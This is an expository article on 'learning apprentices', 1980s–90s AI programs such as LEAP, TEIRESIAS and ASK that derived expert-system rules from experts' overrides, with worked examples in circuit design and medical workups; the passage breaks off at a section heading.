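# Learning apprentices: programs that generalize from an expert's explained actions

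## What was a learning apprentice, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A learning apprentice is an interactive assistant that acquires new rules by observing and analysing the steps its users take in their normal work. AI researchers built most of these programs between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, for jobs such as designing circuits, diagnosing patients and planning military operations. An engineer or doctor used the program like any other advisory software. When the user took a step that none of its rules covered, the program tried to work out why the step made sense, and kept the reasoning in general form for later cases.

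The idea of a learning apprentice grew out of a practical problem with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. These systems worked fairly well once somebody had filled them with knowledge, but that took a very long time.

### Filling a rule base by hand

A rule-based expert system stores its knowledge of a field as if-then rules, which a separate, general-purpose program called the inference engine applies. The usual example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics. One of its rules is, roughly, "If the organism is a gram-negative, anaerobic rod, came from the blood, and probably entered through the gut, then it is a bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.9 out of 1." To test a hypothesis, the engine looks for rules whose conclusions concern it, then for rules that could settle the conditions of those rules, and so on until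 it reaches facts that the user can supply.

Keeping the rules apart from the code made it possible to reuse a program in another field by replacing its rules. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) described how his group removed MYCIN's rules about infections and added 55 rules about lungs to make PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests. On 150 new cases, its diagnoses agreed with the expert's between about 90 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly agreement was defined.

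Someone had to get those 55 rules from a lung specialist. Specialists seldom program, so a knowledge engineer interviewed the expert and wrote down the answers as rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on how MYCIN's rule base grew, describes the routine. The expert proposes a rule, and the engineer encodes it and reruns old cases to see whether anything has broken. The two discuss any problems, then the expert tries new cases until the program makes another mistake, and the process repeats. MYCIN's builders came to regard this loop as one of the key problems in making an expert system. They had also hoped that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts needed to see the neighbouring rules, largely because they found it hard to say how certain a conclusion was except by comparison.

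A deeper reason for the slowness is that much of what a specialist relies on is good guesses and good practice that no textbook records and the specialist cannot simply recite. As Feigenbaum put it, "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." Careful questioning over many specific cases can bring this knowledge out, but it takes time. PUFF took just under 50 hours of the expert's time and just under 20 person-weeks of engineering, which Feigenbaum described as a pleasant surprise. At five days a week, the engineering time works out to slightly more than one rule every two days, including the rest of the building work. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, estimated that interviewing typically yields a few rules per person per day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. Feigenbaum called the problem a "bottleneck", and "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" became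 the standard name for the slow, difficult work of getting enough correct expert knowledge into a rule-based system.

### Better interviews, or no interviews

One remedy was to let software do part of the engineer's job. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) presented TEIRESIAS, a program that let a doctor correct MYCIN directly, and included a complete session with it. MYCIN had attributed an infection to two bacteria. The expert typed in that one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, was wrong and that two others were missing. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule behind the wrong answer, which had fired partly because MYCIN had not established the organism's broad category. It then displayed the two rules that might have established the category and marked the condition on which each had failed. The expert judged both rules sound and concluded that another rule was missing, so he typed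 it in: a primary infection of the blood, cultured from a normally sterile site, points to the family Enterobacteriaceae with certainty 0.8. TEIRESIAS misinterpreted his English at first, and he corrected it. It also displayed a message that existing rules of this kind usually mention where the organism entered the body, and it added that condition with his consent. When MYCIN reran the case, all three errors were gone.

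According to Davis, this worked because the expert had a concrete mistake to correct. An expert asked "What should I know about the patient?" hardly knows where to begin, but one who can see the case, the wrong answer and the reasoning behind it only has to say what the program lacked. Davis staged the demonstration by deleting a rule to create the gap, and the session log gives the expert's name as Dr. Davis. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the infectious-disease specialists on the project never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely, though MYCIN's builders considered the experiment highly successful. TEIRESIAS did not, in Davis's words, "attempt to derive new knowledge on its own", so the expert still had to do the hardest part, which was to stop work, think of the general rule and state it.

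The other remedy was to skip the interview and have a program induce rules from stored cases. Quinlan's ID3 builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification. His example describes fourteen Saturday mornings by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. Nine are suitable for some activity and five are not. Classifying a morning without knowing any of these attributes takes 0.940 bits of information on average. Knowing the outlook reduces that by 0.246 bits, humidity by 0.151, wind by 0.048 and temperature by 0.029, so ID3 tests outlook first and repeats the calculation within each branch. In the finished tree, an overcast morning is always suitable, a sunny one is suitable if the humidity is normal, and a rainy one is suitable if there is no wind.

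The method scaled up well. Quinlan reported correct trees for training sets of up to thirty thousand cases with as many as fifty attributes, and he cited a letter in which Westinghouse credited a commercial relative of ID3 with more than ten million dollars a year in extra revenue. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky claimed that induced rules could do better in practice than rules from interviews, a claim Bloomfield thought important enough to need scrutiny. But induction needs many cases, each labelled with its correct class, and past records may repeat ordinary cases and leave out rare ones. An expert can prepare a careful set of teaching examples instead, but that brings back the labour. The tree also contains no reason why humidity should matter on a sunny morning, beyond the fact that it did in the fourteen cases.

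### Learning from an override

In a 1983 lecture, Tom Mitchell pointed to apprenticeship as a promising line of research. Two years later, Mitchell, Sridhar Mahadevan and Louis Steinberg defined learning apprentices as systems that "directly assimilate new knowledge by observing and analyzing the problem solving steps" that users contribute through their normal use of the system. Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins quote this definition in *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*.

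A learning apprentice learns during normal use. It starts out as a working adviser with an incomplete set of rules. It proposes the next step in a design, for example, and the user accepts or overrides the proposal. An ordinary expert system would learn nothing from the override, but a learning apprentice treats it as a training example of a rule it lacked. The example pairs a situation with what a competent person did in it. The expert provides it without being interviewed or doing any work beyond the job in hand. The override also shows where the rules are incomplete, which is the kind of focus Davis had valued in TEIRESIAS.

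Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg also suggested that if a thousand designers each worked with a copy of the program, one could pool what all the copies had learned. The shared rule base would draw on far more design work than any single expert could describe to a knowledge engineer.

Dietterich and colleagues thought the focus on learning apprentices was perhaps the most significant new development at the 1985 conference, though more in methodology than in science. They placed TEIRESIAS at the start of this line of work. In both cases, an expert improves a running system while working on a particular problem. But with TEIRESIAS the expert stated the new rule in general terms, whereas a learning apprentice has to derive the general rule itself from a single action.

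### From one example to a rule

People can learn a general rule from one example by understanding what they see. A program that only compares cases cannot, because a designer's choice has hundreds of features and a single case does not show which of them mattered. *Explanation-Based Learning*, Ellman's survey of the method, describes a student watching a teacher play Hearts, a card game in which players try not to win tricks that contain hearts. Another player leads the eight of hearts. The teacher holds the queen, seven, four and two, and plays the seven. The student reasons that the teacher wants to lose this trick, that high cards are dangerous to keep, and that the seven is the highest heart sure to lose to an eight. This reasoning does not depend on the score or on this being the fourth trick, so the student can drop those details and keep the rule that, when a trick contains hearts,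 a player should play the highest legal card guaranteed to lose it.

The student could do this only because he already knew the rules of the game. A learning apprentice's equivalent is its domain theory, the facts and rules about a field that the program already has and uses to explain an action. An explanation here is a chain of inference from the domain theory showing that an action achieves a goal. Explanation-based generalization forms a general rule from one example by keeping only the features the explanation depends on.

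Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, turned this into a definite procedure and worked it through on the problem of when one may safely put one object on top of another. The procedure needs four inputs:

- **A goal concept**, the thing to learn, in abstract terms. It is safe to stack x on y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y.
- **A training example.** A red box stands on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1.
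- **A domain theory.** Weight is volume times density. One object is lighter than another if its weight is less. An end table weighs 5 by default.
- **A list of usable features**, which the paper terms the operationality criterion. The finished rule may mention only properties that are easy to look up or test, such as volume, density, colour, or whether one number is less than another.

Without the last item there would be nothing to learn, since the goal concept is already a correct definition of itself. But a description of a box doesn't include whether it is "safe to stack".

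The first step is to explain the example by proving that it is safe to stack the box on the table. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the table weighs 5 because it is an end table. The box is therefore lighter than the table, so it is safe to stack the box on it. The proof uses the volume and density of the box and the fact that the other object is an end table. It doesn't use the colours, so the generalization leaves them out.

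The second step is to generalize, by going back through the proof from the goal and asking at each link what must hold for that link to go through. For x to be safe on y, it is enough that x is lighter than y. For that, it is enough that x has some weight w₁, y has some weight w₂, and w₁ < w₂. The theory gives w₁ as the volume v of x times its density d, and it gives w₂ as 5 whenever y is an end table. What remains is a rule in usable terms:

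*If x has volume v and density d, if v × d < 5, and if y is an end table, then it is safe to stack x on y.*

Several earlier programs had generalized by turning the particular values in an explanation into variables. The stacking example shows why this does not always work. The 0.1 has to become a product of two variables, while the 5 has to stay a 5 because it is the only weight the theory supplies for an end table. The proof directly provides the condition involving the product of volume and density, whereas a method based on comparing examples would have had to consider a great many simpler, irrelevant features first.

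Mitchell and colleagues accept that the rule followed from knowledge the program already had, but they still count deriving it as learning. They compare this to chess, where the rules of the game imply the best strategy, yet a person who knows the rules still has nearly everything to learn about playing.

### A proof that it works, and the reason behind it

The more serious limit is the theory. The method produces justified rules only if the theory is enough to prove that the example is an example of the goal. Mitchell and colleagues thought this requirement reasonable for chess and circuit design but unrealistic for most real tasks. A theory may be incomplete, as economics is for proving that a share will double in price. It may be complete but far too slow to use, as the rules of chess are for judging an opening move. It may also contradict itself, as the stacking theory does. Suppose an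 end table's volume and density give it a weight of 2. The theory also gives it a default weight of 5, so the learned rule would allow a box of weight 4 to be stacked on it, even though the box is twice as heavy as the table. Somebody also has to write the theory, so the apprentice relieves the knowledge acquisition bottleneck only where a field's principles are easier to write down than its rules of thumb.

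Even with a perfect theory, a program can prove that an action works without finding the expert's reason for it. In the stacking example, the goal concept counts a stack as safe if the lower object is sturdy or the upper one is light. The program proved its case by weight, but the person who put the box on the table may have relied only on the table's being sturdy. Both reasons are sound, but they lead to different rules. A rule based on sturdiness approves a heavy trunk on a sturdy table, while the rule based on weight doesn't determine whether that is safe. The single action of placing the box doesn't show which reason the expert had. The main learning apprentices took rather different approaches to whether the resulting rule captures what the expert meant.

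LEAP, the circuit-design program of Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg, worked in a field with a theory strong enough to prove that a designer's circuit did what it should. ODYSSEUS followed a doctor's questions to a patient, and when it could not explain one, it searched for the medical knowledge it lacked. The DISCIPLE programs, first in manufacturing and later in military planning, began with a weak theory, one too incomplete or unreliable to prove that an expert's action was correct, so they needed the expert's help to find an explanation.

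## How did LEAP turn one designer's circuit into a general rule?

LEAP was an addition to VEXED (the VLSI Expert Editor), a program that a group at Rutgers University had built to help people design digital circuits. VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, means putting many thousands of transistors on one chip. VEXED had rules for breaking a circuit into parts, but its users could ignore the rules and draw the parts by hand. LEAP was built to turn a hand-drawn design into a new rule for VEXED.

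### The design assistant under LEAP

To design each block of a large circuit independently, a designer would have to settle in advance exactly what passes between the blocks. This is usually impossible, because it depends on how the blocks turn out. Steinberg, who described VEXED and the first experiments with it in 1987, based the program on how human designers handle this problem. They leave the connections between blocks partly open, and each decision about one block then narrows the choices for the others. For example, if one block sends its bits one at a time, the next block has to accept them one at a time. Steinberg called working out these consequences constraint propagation.

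VEXED kept a list of the blocks still to design, found the rules that applied to each, and propagated the constraints, while the user decided which block to work on next and which rule to apply. This made the computer responsible for completeness and consistency and left strategy to the user. Steinberg's group soon saw that the arrangement was too simple for realistic designs, but kept to it as far as possible to find out where it failed. They also reused almost all the code, with a different set of rules, in an assistant for mechanical design.

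In VEXED, a block is called a module and can be one component or a group of them. The wires between modules carry streams of values. Each value has a type (such as true-or-false), a timing, and an encoding, which is the voltage that represents it. LEAP was meant to learn implementation rules, the rules for splitting modules that Steinberg called refinement rules. Each one gives a correct way to build a module. For example, under VEXED's INCLUDE-MEMORY rule, a module whose output depends on an earlier input can be built from a memory that holds the earlier value and a second module that uses the stored value to compute the output.

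In Steinberg's sample session, the user designs one cell of a content-addressable memory, which a computer searches by content instead of by address. The cell must store the bit on its DATA-IN line whenever its LOAD line is high, and indicate whether the stored bit equals the one on its MATCH line. The user enters this requirement as a formula. The screen shows an empty rectangle for the cell and a single pending task, to refine it. When the user selects the task, VEXED finds eight rules that apply. The user picks INCLUDE-MEMORY, which fits because the output depends on a DATA-IN value from an earlier time. The rectangle now contains a memory for the bit and a module for the comparison, each with its own specification and entry in the task list. The user keeps refining modules until they become actual circuitry, such as a loop of inverters (gates that turn true into false and false into true)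 to hold the bit.

Another Rutgers program, CRITTER, propagated the constraints. It could reason backwards through a module, from requirements on the output to requirements on the inputs, or forwards, from a description of the inputs to a description of the output. Either way, it substituted one expression into another and then simplified the result, because the expressions quickly became very large. CRITTER could also verify that a signal met its specification.

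At any point the user could reject all of VEXED's suggestions and draw the inside of a module by hand. Steinberg saw two advantages in this. First, VEXED could be useful while its rule base was still small, because covering 90 per cent of the steps in a range of designs probably takes far fewer rules than covering all of them. Second, a program could infer the missing rules from the steps the user drew by hand. Steinberg thought this would be relatively easy because an implementation rule doesn't specify when its construction is the best choice, so the program only has to establish that the design works, not why the user preferred it to others.

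### What happened when students used VEXED

By 1987, VEXED had about 50 rules, which covered most of the standard ways of building true-or-false functions in NMOS, a chip technology of the time, and a few of the circuits that store a bit. About ten student teams, mostly pairs, used VEXED for a homework assignment in a VLSI design class. Each team designed either a full adder, which adds two bits and a carry, or one of two other small circuits of about the same size. Steinberg asked whether an assistant of this kind could be built and whether designers could use it, and he answered both questions with a qualified yes.

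Steinberg estimated that a version of VEXED for professional designers would need fewer than 1,000 rules, which the tools of the day could handle. Constraint propagation was a bigger problem. A full adder described at the transistor level had about 20 modules, and after each step a Xerox 1109 workstation took five to ten minutes to propagate the constraints, a delay he called barely tolerable. His first impression was that this time grew only slightly more slowly than the size of the circuit, so anything much larger would have been impractical. VEXED propagated every constraint everywhere as soon as it could, and the group was looking into limiting or delaying some of that work.

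About half the students came from electrical engineering and had no background in AI. They had to write specifications in an unfamiliar notation, and they got no more help than students usually got with other design programs in the course. They still succeeded in specifying and designing their circuits, except for a few stopped by minor bugs in VEXED.

But some of the circuits were "wildly sub-optimal", with many more transistors than necessary. The students were inexperienced and complained that they could not work out from the descriptions what each rule did. Steinberg suspected a deeper cause as well. He was a better designer than the students and knew the rules well, but he had to think very hard to get much better circuits out of VEXED. VEXED showed how earlier decisions limited the current choice, but not how the current choice would limit later ones. The user therefore needed a plan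 for the whole circuit, but VEXED could not represent such plans, so it could not help make one. It did have a few rules for tidying up, such as replacing two inverters in a row with a plain wire, but the students did not use them.

Learning more implementation rules would not have solved this problem and might have made it worse. With several hundred more rules, VEXED would have given users longer lists of correct choices but no more guidance on which to pick.

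The plan for LEAP included a trial with VLSI students, but the class used VEXED alone for the homework assignment, so the assignment did not test LEAP's learning. Steinberg described the first version of LEAP as "almost completed" and reported no use of it by students.

### Three NOR gates

Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg (1985), in *LEAP*, explained the learning method with a small module. It has four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d, and its output must be:

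(a or b) and (c or d)

The user overrides VEXED and draws three NOR gates. A NOR gate's output is true only when both inputs are false. One gate takes a and b, another takes c and d, and the third takes the outputs of the first two.

The specification contains no NOR, and the obvious design would be two OR gates feeding an AND gate. But in NMOS, a two-input NOR gate takes three transistors. An OR gate takes five because it is a NOR gate followed by an inverter, and an AND gate also takes five. The obvious design needs 15 transistors, and the user's needs nine.

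A single case is easy to check. Suppose a is true and the other inputs are false. The gate for a and b gives false, and the gate for c and d gives true, so the last gate gives false. That is correct, since neither c nor d is true. If d now becomes true, both front gates give false and the last gate gives true.

LEAP's training example consists of the module's specification and the user's circuit. From this example, LEAP has to produce a rule with a condition, which describes the modules for which the design is correct, and an action, which describes the design. If LEAP simply stored the specification as the condition and the circuit as the action, the rule would be useful only when the same module came up again.

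Part of the condition concerns the physical signals. Logic gates work on voltages, and they take time to respond. LEAP starts with the required output and reasons backwards through the last gate, then through the other two, to work out what is required of a, b, c and d. CRITTER did this kind of backward reasoning for VEXED. For the timing to work, the four signals must overlap by more than 3 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). If a disappears just as d arrives, the circuit never has all four values together for long enough to produce the right answer, even if every gate is working perfectly.

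The inputs must also have the right encoding. A NOR gate computes NOR only if a high voltage represents true. VEXED's designers sometimes chose the opposite encoding, as in the memory cell described above, where a low output voltage represents true. If low represented true throughout the user's circuit, each of the three gates would give false only when both its inputs were true, and the same hardware would compute (a and b) or (c and d) instead. The backward reasoning therefore has to establish which encoding the inputs need as well as when they must arrive.

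Next, LEAP proves that the circuit computes the specified function. Mitchell and colleagues called their method verification-based learning, because the explanation is a proof of the kind that engineers use to verify a finished design. With "not" for the opposite of a true-or-false value, the proof goes as follows:

1. By the definition of NOR, the two front gates produce *not (a or b)* and *not (c or d)*.
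2. The last gate applies NOR to these, so the output is *not (not (a or b) or not (c or d))*.
3. By De Morgan's law, *not (X or Y)* equals *(not X) and (not Y)*. The output is therefore *not not (a or b) and not not (c or d)*.
4. Two nots cancel out, which leaves *(a or b) and (c or d)*, the specification.

LEAP then generalizes the proof as in the stacking example. De Morgan's law holds for any true-or-false expressions X and Y, and two nots always cancel. Neither step depends on X being "a or b" or on Y being "c or d". X and Y can therefore be any boolean functions, meaning functions whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, provided that some part of the circuit produces their negations. Leaving aside the conditions on timing and encoding, the implementation rule is roughly:

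*If a module must compute "f and g", where f and g are any boolean functions, then one correct way to build it is to connect a module that computes "not f" and a module that computes "not g" to a NOR gate.*

The user's front gates were NOR gates only because f was "a or b", and the negation of an OR is a NOR. The general rule replaces these gates with modules still to be designed, like the memory and the comparison in the earlier session.

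The rule from the proof covers many more functions than LEAP could have covered by replacing the names of the four signals with variables. That would have produced a rule only for functions of the form (p or q) and (r or s). To build "a and not b", for example, the rule from the proof requires "not a" and "not not b", which is b, so the circuit is one inverter and one NOR gate. The rule also handles a conjunction of three functions, because g can itself be a conjunction, which the user can build by applying the rule again.

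The method misses some generalizations that a person might make. Ellman mentions a logic circuits textbook that shows a three-bit shift register, a row of one-bit memories that pass their bits along, and then asks the student to design a four-bit one. Replacing the expressions in a proof with variables would not produce the four-bit design, because a proof about three stages would still have three stages. LEAP can extend its conjunction rule to three functions only because the rule can be applied inside itself.

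The generalization also depends on how the circuit is proved correct. Four inputs have only 16 combinations of true and false, so a program could verify the user's circuit by trying them all. That would prove the circuit correct just as firmly, but it wouldn't show which features of the specification mattered, because each check uses the whole circuit and the whole formula. The step-by-step proof shows that the insides of f and g make no difference.

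A program with these laws of logic could in principle have found the three-gate circuit without a designer, but it could also have found endless other correct circuits, including absurd ones with long chains of inverters that cancel each other out. LEAP relies on the designer to supply a circuit worth considering, then works out how widely that circuit applies.

### Correct for more cases than the designer had in mind

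LEAP makes the rule as broad as the proof allows, which may be broader than the designer would have wanted. Suppose a later module must output true when a, b, c and d are all false. This is equivalent to "(neither a nor b) and (neither c nor d)", so the rule applies. The negation of "neither a nor b" is "a or b", which takes an OR gate of five transistors. The other half takes another five, and the final NOR gate takes three, for a total of 13. A single four-input NOR gate computes the same function with five transistors.

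The rule is also correct in this case, but a designer who drew the first circuit to save transistors would not use it here. The proof does not consider the number of transistors, so LEAP needed separate control rules to rank correct designs. It learned those rules with a different technique.

Mitchell and colleagues named three limits on verification-based learning. One is that the user's steps may differ in size from the program's. VEXED took several steps to design the memory cell, but an experienced engineer might draw the whole cell at once. LEAP would then have to explain the entire drawing as a single step. Even if it succeeded, the resulting rule would suit modules that needed a similar cell, and VEXED would not gain separate rules for adding a memory or comparing two bits, which would be useful in many more circuits.

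Some of a designer's steps may not split a module. Steinberg pointed out that a designer may put a converter between two modules when one sends its bits one at a time and the other expects them all at once. The designer may also rewrite a complicated formula in an equivalent form before starting to build it. Steinberg expected that VEXED could be extended to include such operations, but an implementation rule, which replaces one module with several, does not describe them.

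Another limit is the time verification takes. The proof for the three NOR gates takes four lines, but the expressions grow as a program substitutes the behaviour of one module into another. Testing every combination of inputs also soon becomes impractical, because each extra input doubles the number of combinations. A circuit that adds two 16-bit numbers has 32 inputs and more than four billion combinations. CRITTER's delays of five to ten minutes came from the same kind of symbol substitution, on circuits of about 20 modules. Slow verification also makes the mismatch in step size more serious, since the program has more to prove when a user draws more at once.

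Verification protected LEAP's rule base from a designer's mistakes only within the limits of its circuit theory. If the user had drawn an AND gate in place of the last NOR gate, the circuit would have given true only when all four inputs were false. It would not have matched the specification, so LEAP would have had no proof to generalize. But the theory left out some physical effects, such as parasitic capacitance, the unintended capacity of wires and transistors to hold electric charge. That charge has to build up or drain before the voltage can change, so a signal may arrive later than the theory predicts. An incorrect circuit could therefore pass verification, and LEAP would turn it into a rule.

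An error of this kind would spread beyond one design, because the faulty rule would offer the same construction for every module that met its condition. If designers pooled their rules, the error would reach all of them. Ellman notes that programs of this type usually state their background knowledge explicitly, so human experts can evaluate it before the program processes any examples. That should help an engineer find a false statement about a gate, but an effect that nobody has written down is harder to spot.

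Missing physics can also stop LEAP from learning a good design. NMOS designers often store a bit briefly as charge on the capacitance that the theory leaves out. The designer knows why such a circuit works, but LEAP cannot prove that it does using a theory without capacitance. LEAP would then have no explanation from which to make a rule, however often the designer used the circuit.

### Learning rules that people had already written

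*An Apprentice-Based Approach to Knowledge Acquisition* (Mahadevan, 1993) reported an experiment comparing what LEAP could learn with a hand-built knowledge base for boolean circuit design. By then, LEAP used verification-based learning to learn ways of splitting a module, and another technique to learn which way to recommend when several would work. LEAP could learn "a significant subset" of the hand-built knowledge base. The experiment also revealed some limitations, and Mahadevan used the results to suggest further research on building effective learning apprentices.

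A hand-made knowledge base is a good standard for judging LEAP's rules because a proof can show that a rule is correct but not that it is useful. LEAP could generalize correct but pointless circuits indefinitely. If it learns a rule that someone had already written by hand, that is at least some evidence that the rule is useful. The result therefore supports the claim that observing single design steps can replace some of the work of writing implementation rules.

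It supports that claim only for favourable conditions. Boolean functions are the part of circuit design where a few laws of logic can prove the most and where effects such as capacitance matter least to the proof. Even there, LEAP could learn only some of the hand-written rules.

Relearning known rules also doesn't show how much labour LEAP would have saved. At Quinlan's estimate of a few rules per person per day, a knowledge engineer could write 50 rules, the number VEXED had in 1987, in a few weeks. An apprentice would have been most valuable for writing the 1,000 rules that Steinberg gave as an upper estimate for professional use, which would take a knowledge engineer a year or more. To learn those rules, LEAP would have needed a theory that also covered the other circuits and types of data that professional designers use.

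## Can a program tell why an expert chose an action, and not only why it works?

When a designer overrides VEXED and draws three NOR gates, she produces a correct circuit and also chooses it over all the other correct ones. LEAP's proof shows why the circuit works but not why she chose it, because equally good proofs exist for circuits she would never have drawn.

Control knowledge is knowledge for choosing among several actions that would all work. Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg kept LEAP's control rules separate from its implementation rules, so LEAP could learn what works even from designers with poor judgement. If a designer draws a wasteful circuit that meets its specification, the implementation rule that LEAP learns from it is still true, although a rule recommending the circuit would be bad advice, because the circuit is one correct way to build the module.

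A preference is also harder to prove. A program can show that a circuit is correct using only the circuit and its specification, but to show that it is the best choice, the program has to compare it with every alternative, including those nobody has drawn. In Steinberg's sample session, VEXED found eight rules that applied to the first step. A rule can leave new modules to design, so the full consequences of choosing it are unknown until the design is finished. If a design took five steps, with eight possible rules at each, there would be 8⁵ = 32,768 finished designs to compare. The program would also need to know what the designer meant by "best".

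### One circuit, three possible reasons

A made-up example shows how little a single choice reveals. In simple NMOS logic, a NOR or NAND gate with *n* inputs takes *n* + 1 transistors, and an inverter takes two. Suppose every gate adds the same delay, and the designer's library of ready-drawn cells has inverters and two-input NOR gates but no NAND gates.

For LEAP's module, the three NOR gates take 9 transistors, while two ORs and an AND take 15. Each signal passes through two gates in the NOR circuit and four in the other, because every OR and AND ends in an inverter. The AND also requires a NAND gate, which the library doesn't have. The designer may have wanted fewer transistors, less delay, or a circuit made entirely of ready-drawn cells from the library. The proof of correctness doesn't involve any of these reasons, so it is compatible with all three.

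The next module could tell them apart. Suppose it must compute (a and b) or (c and (d or e or f)). Here are three correct designs:

| Design | Transistors | Gates on the longest path | Library cells only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine d, e and f first, then use NAND gates | 15 | 4 | No |
| Pair c with d, e and f separately, using only NAND gates | 17 | 2 | No |
| Use only two-input NOR gates and inverters | 25 | 6 | Yes |

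The first design uses six transistors for a three-input NOR gate and an inverter, which together compute "d or e or f", and nine more for three two-input NAND gates. The second has four two-input NAND gates feeding a four-input NAND gate, and the third has five NOR gates and five inverters.

A designer who wanted to save transistors would choose the first of these, one who wanted speed the second, and one who wanted to avoid drawing new cells the third. LEAP could verify all three, but a program that had attributed the first circuit to the wrong reason would now recommend a working design that the designer didn't want.

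### Knowing what matters without knowing the answer

LEAP's way of learning preferences relied on determinations. A determination is a statement that one set of features fixes the value of another, without saying what the value is. Formally, P determines Q if:

*For all x and y, if P(x) = P(y), then Q(x) = Q(y).*

In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell used two cars to show that the amount of similarity doesn't determine whether an analogy is sound. Bob and John both own 1982 Mustangs with the same design and engine, in the same condition. If Bob's car is worth about $3,500, so is John's, because those features determine a car's value. But if Bob's car is red, John's may still be blue, even though the cars are equally similar in both arguments.

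A determination is weaker than an ordinary rule. If a program already had the rule that every such Mustang is worth $3,500, it would learn nothing from looking at Bob's car. The determination doesn't specify the price, so the program can learn it from that one example. Davies and Russell pointed out that in explanation-based generalization, the learned rule was already implicit in the program's knowledge. With a determination, a single example can add something the program could not have derived.

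They also expected determinations to be easier to get from an expert than a complete theory. The knowledge engineer can ask, "What are the factors which go into making decisions about Q?" An expert may well be able to list the factors without being able to say how they combine.

Mahadevan and Tadepalli, in *Quantifying Prior Determination Knowledge Using the PAC Learning Model*, calculated how much this kind of knowledge helps. Their method starts by counting the functions that are still possible given what the learner knows. If there are N, then by a theorem of Natarajan's the following number of random examples is enough:

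(1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

With that many examples, the learner has a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a function that is wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases.

Suppose a yes-or-no decision may depend on ten yes-or-no features. The features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. About 7,130 examples are enough for a learner to be 95 per cent sure that its error rate is no higher than 10 per cent. If the learner knows that three particular features determine the decision, only 2⁸ = 256 functions remain, and 86 examples are enough. A teacher who chose one example of each combination of those three features would need only eight.

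Few real determinations hold without exception. Mahadevan and Tadepalli's standard example is that nationality determines language, which fails for countries with several languages. They analysed weaker versions, including one in which people of the same nationality share at least one language and one that allows a small number of exceptions. Minor changes in the definition could greatly change how many examples a learner needed. This matters for an apprentice because a designer who usually saves transistors may still make exceptions.

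### How LEAP learned to rank designs

Mahadevan's *Using Determinations in EBL* (1989) proposed determinations to handle incomplete domain theories. Determinations mark the gaps in a theory, and the program fills a gap by using an example to extract an ordinary if-then rule from the determination. By 1993, LEAP had a technique called PED that extended explanation-based learning to theories of this kind. Mahadevan used PED to extend LEAP's partial theory of circuit cost and to learn control rules for ranking ways of splitting a module.

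Two determinations, invented here as an illustration, show how this can work:

1. *The type of a gate and its number of inputs determine how many transistors it takes.* The program has no figure for a two-input NOR gate. It examines one, counts three transistors, and adds the rule that every two-input NOR gate takes three. Once it has done the same for the other gates, it can work out that the two circuits for LEAP's module take 9 and 15.
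2. *Whether a correct design takes fewer transistors than its rival determines whether the designer prefers it.* The designer chooses the 9-transistor circuit over the 15-transistor one. The program can now explain the choice and generalize it into a control rule, which is to prefer whichever correct design takes fewer transistors. The rule doesn't mention NOR gates, because the explanation doesn't depend on them.

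The program learned a preference from one choice, without searching through thousands of finished designs. Somebody had already told it that transistor count mattered, so it only had to learn that the designer wanted fewer transistors.

In the 1993 experiment, LEAP used PED together with its verification method to relearn part of a hand-built knowledge base. That knowledge base records what engineers thought was good practice in general, so matching it cannot show that PED found the reason for a particular user's choice.

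### Asking the expert for a reason

A program can also ask the expert why they chose an action. Gruber (1989), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Strategic Knowledge*, did this with a program called ASK. He uses "strategic knowledge" to mean control knowledge about actions with effects outside the program, such as ordering a medical test. He demonstrated ASK on a new version of MUM, a program that planned workups for patients with chest or abdominal pain. A workup is the series of questions, examinations, tests and trial treatments that leads to a diagnosis.

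Knowledge engineers interviewed a doctor for the original MUM, and he advised starting with cheap, fast tests and guarding the patient against any dangerous disease. A program can't follow this advice until somebody specifies which tests are cheap, when to suspect a dangerous disease, and what to do when the two goals conflict. Gruber observed that experts found it much easier to justify a particular choice than to state a general strategy. ASK therefore collected such justifications and turned them into general rules, which Gruber called strategy rules.

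In his sample dialogue, MUM has run out of cheap questions and recommends seven tests and trial treatments as equally suitable. The doctor interrupts and marks the electrocardiogram (EKG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as a good choice and the upper-GI series, a set of X-rays of the upper digestive tract, as a worse one. ASK first determines which kind of rule is missing. MUM's focus rules propose actions, its filter rules remove unsuitable ones, and its selection rules pick the best of those that remain. Since the existing rules recommended both tests, the missing rule must be a selection rule that fits the EKG but not the X-rays.

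ASK then displays the reasons behind MUM's own recommendation, and the doctor adds to them by clicking on facts about the EKG. She clicks on its low cost. She also wants to give its speed as a reason, but MUM has no feature for time, so she defines one and enters how long each diagnostic test takes. ASK replaces the EKG with a variable so that the rule can apply to other tests. To find out how much time would be acceptable, it presents the doctor with hypothetical cases, starting with an EKG that takes no time at all. The resulting rule is roughly:

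*If the goal is to gather evidence for the current hypotheses, select a test that could provide some, costs little, and takes no more than a few hours.*

The doctor sees a paraphrase of the rule and its effect before she approves it. MUM now recommends only the EKG.

In a second dialogue, the patient may have a very serious condition that needs immediate diagnosis. MUM recommends a cheap trial of nitroglycerine. The doctor prefers a stress test, which costs more but could settle the question. ASK turns her justification into a rule that disregards cost in such cases and overrides the rule favouring cheap tests. ASK could not have learned this exception from the choice of the EKG alone.

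Gruber used ASK to rebuild MUM's original strategy from scratch. The doctor who had been MUM's expert managed to add to an existing strategy, then taught a colleague to use ASK. The colleague wanted MUM to ask all the questions of one kind before any of another kind, but his answers led ASK to create a filter rule, which permanently banned the second kind. The mistake became apparent only when MUM had run out of questions of the first kind and could recommend nothing more. The colleague had a clear reason and had tried to give it, but he didn't understand the difference between a filter rule and a selection rule.

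### A valid explanation, but not the expert's

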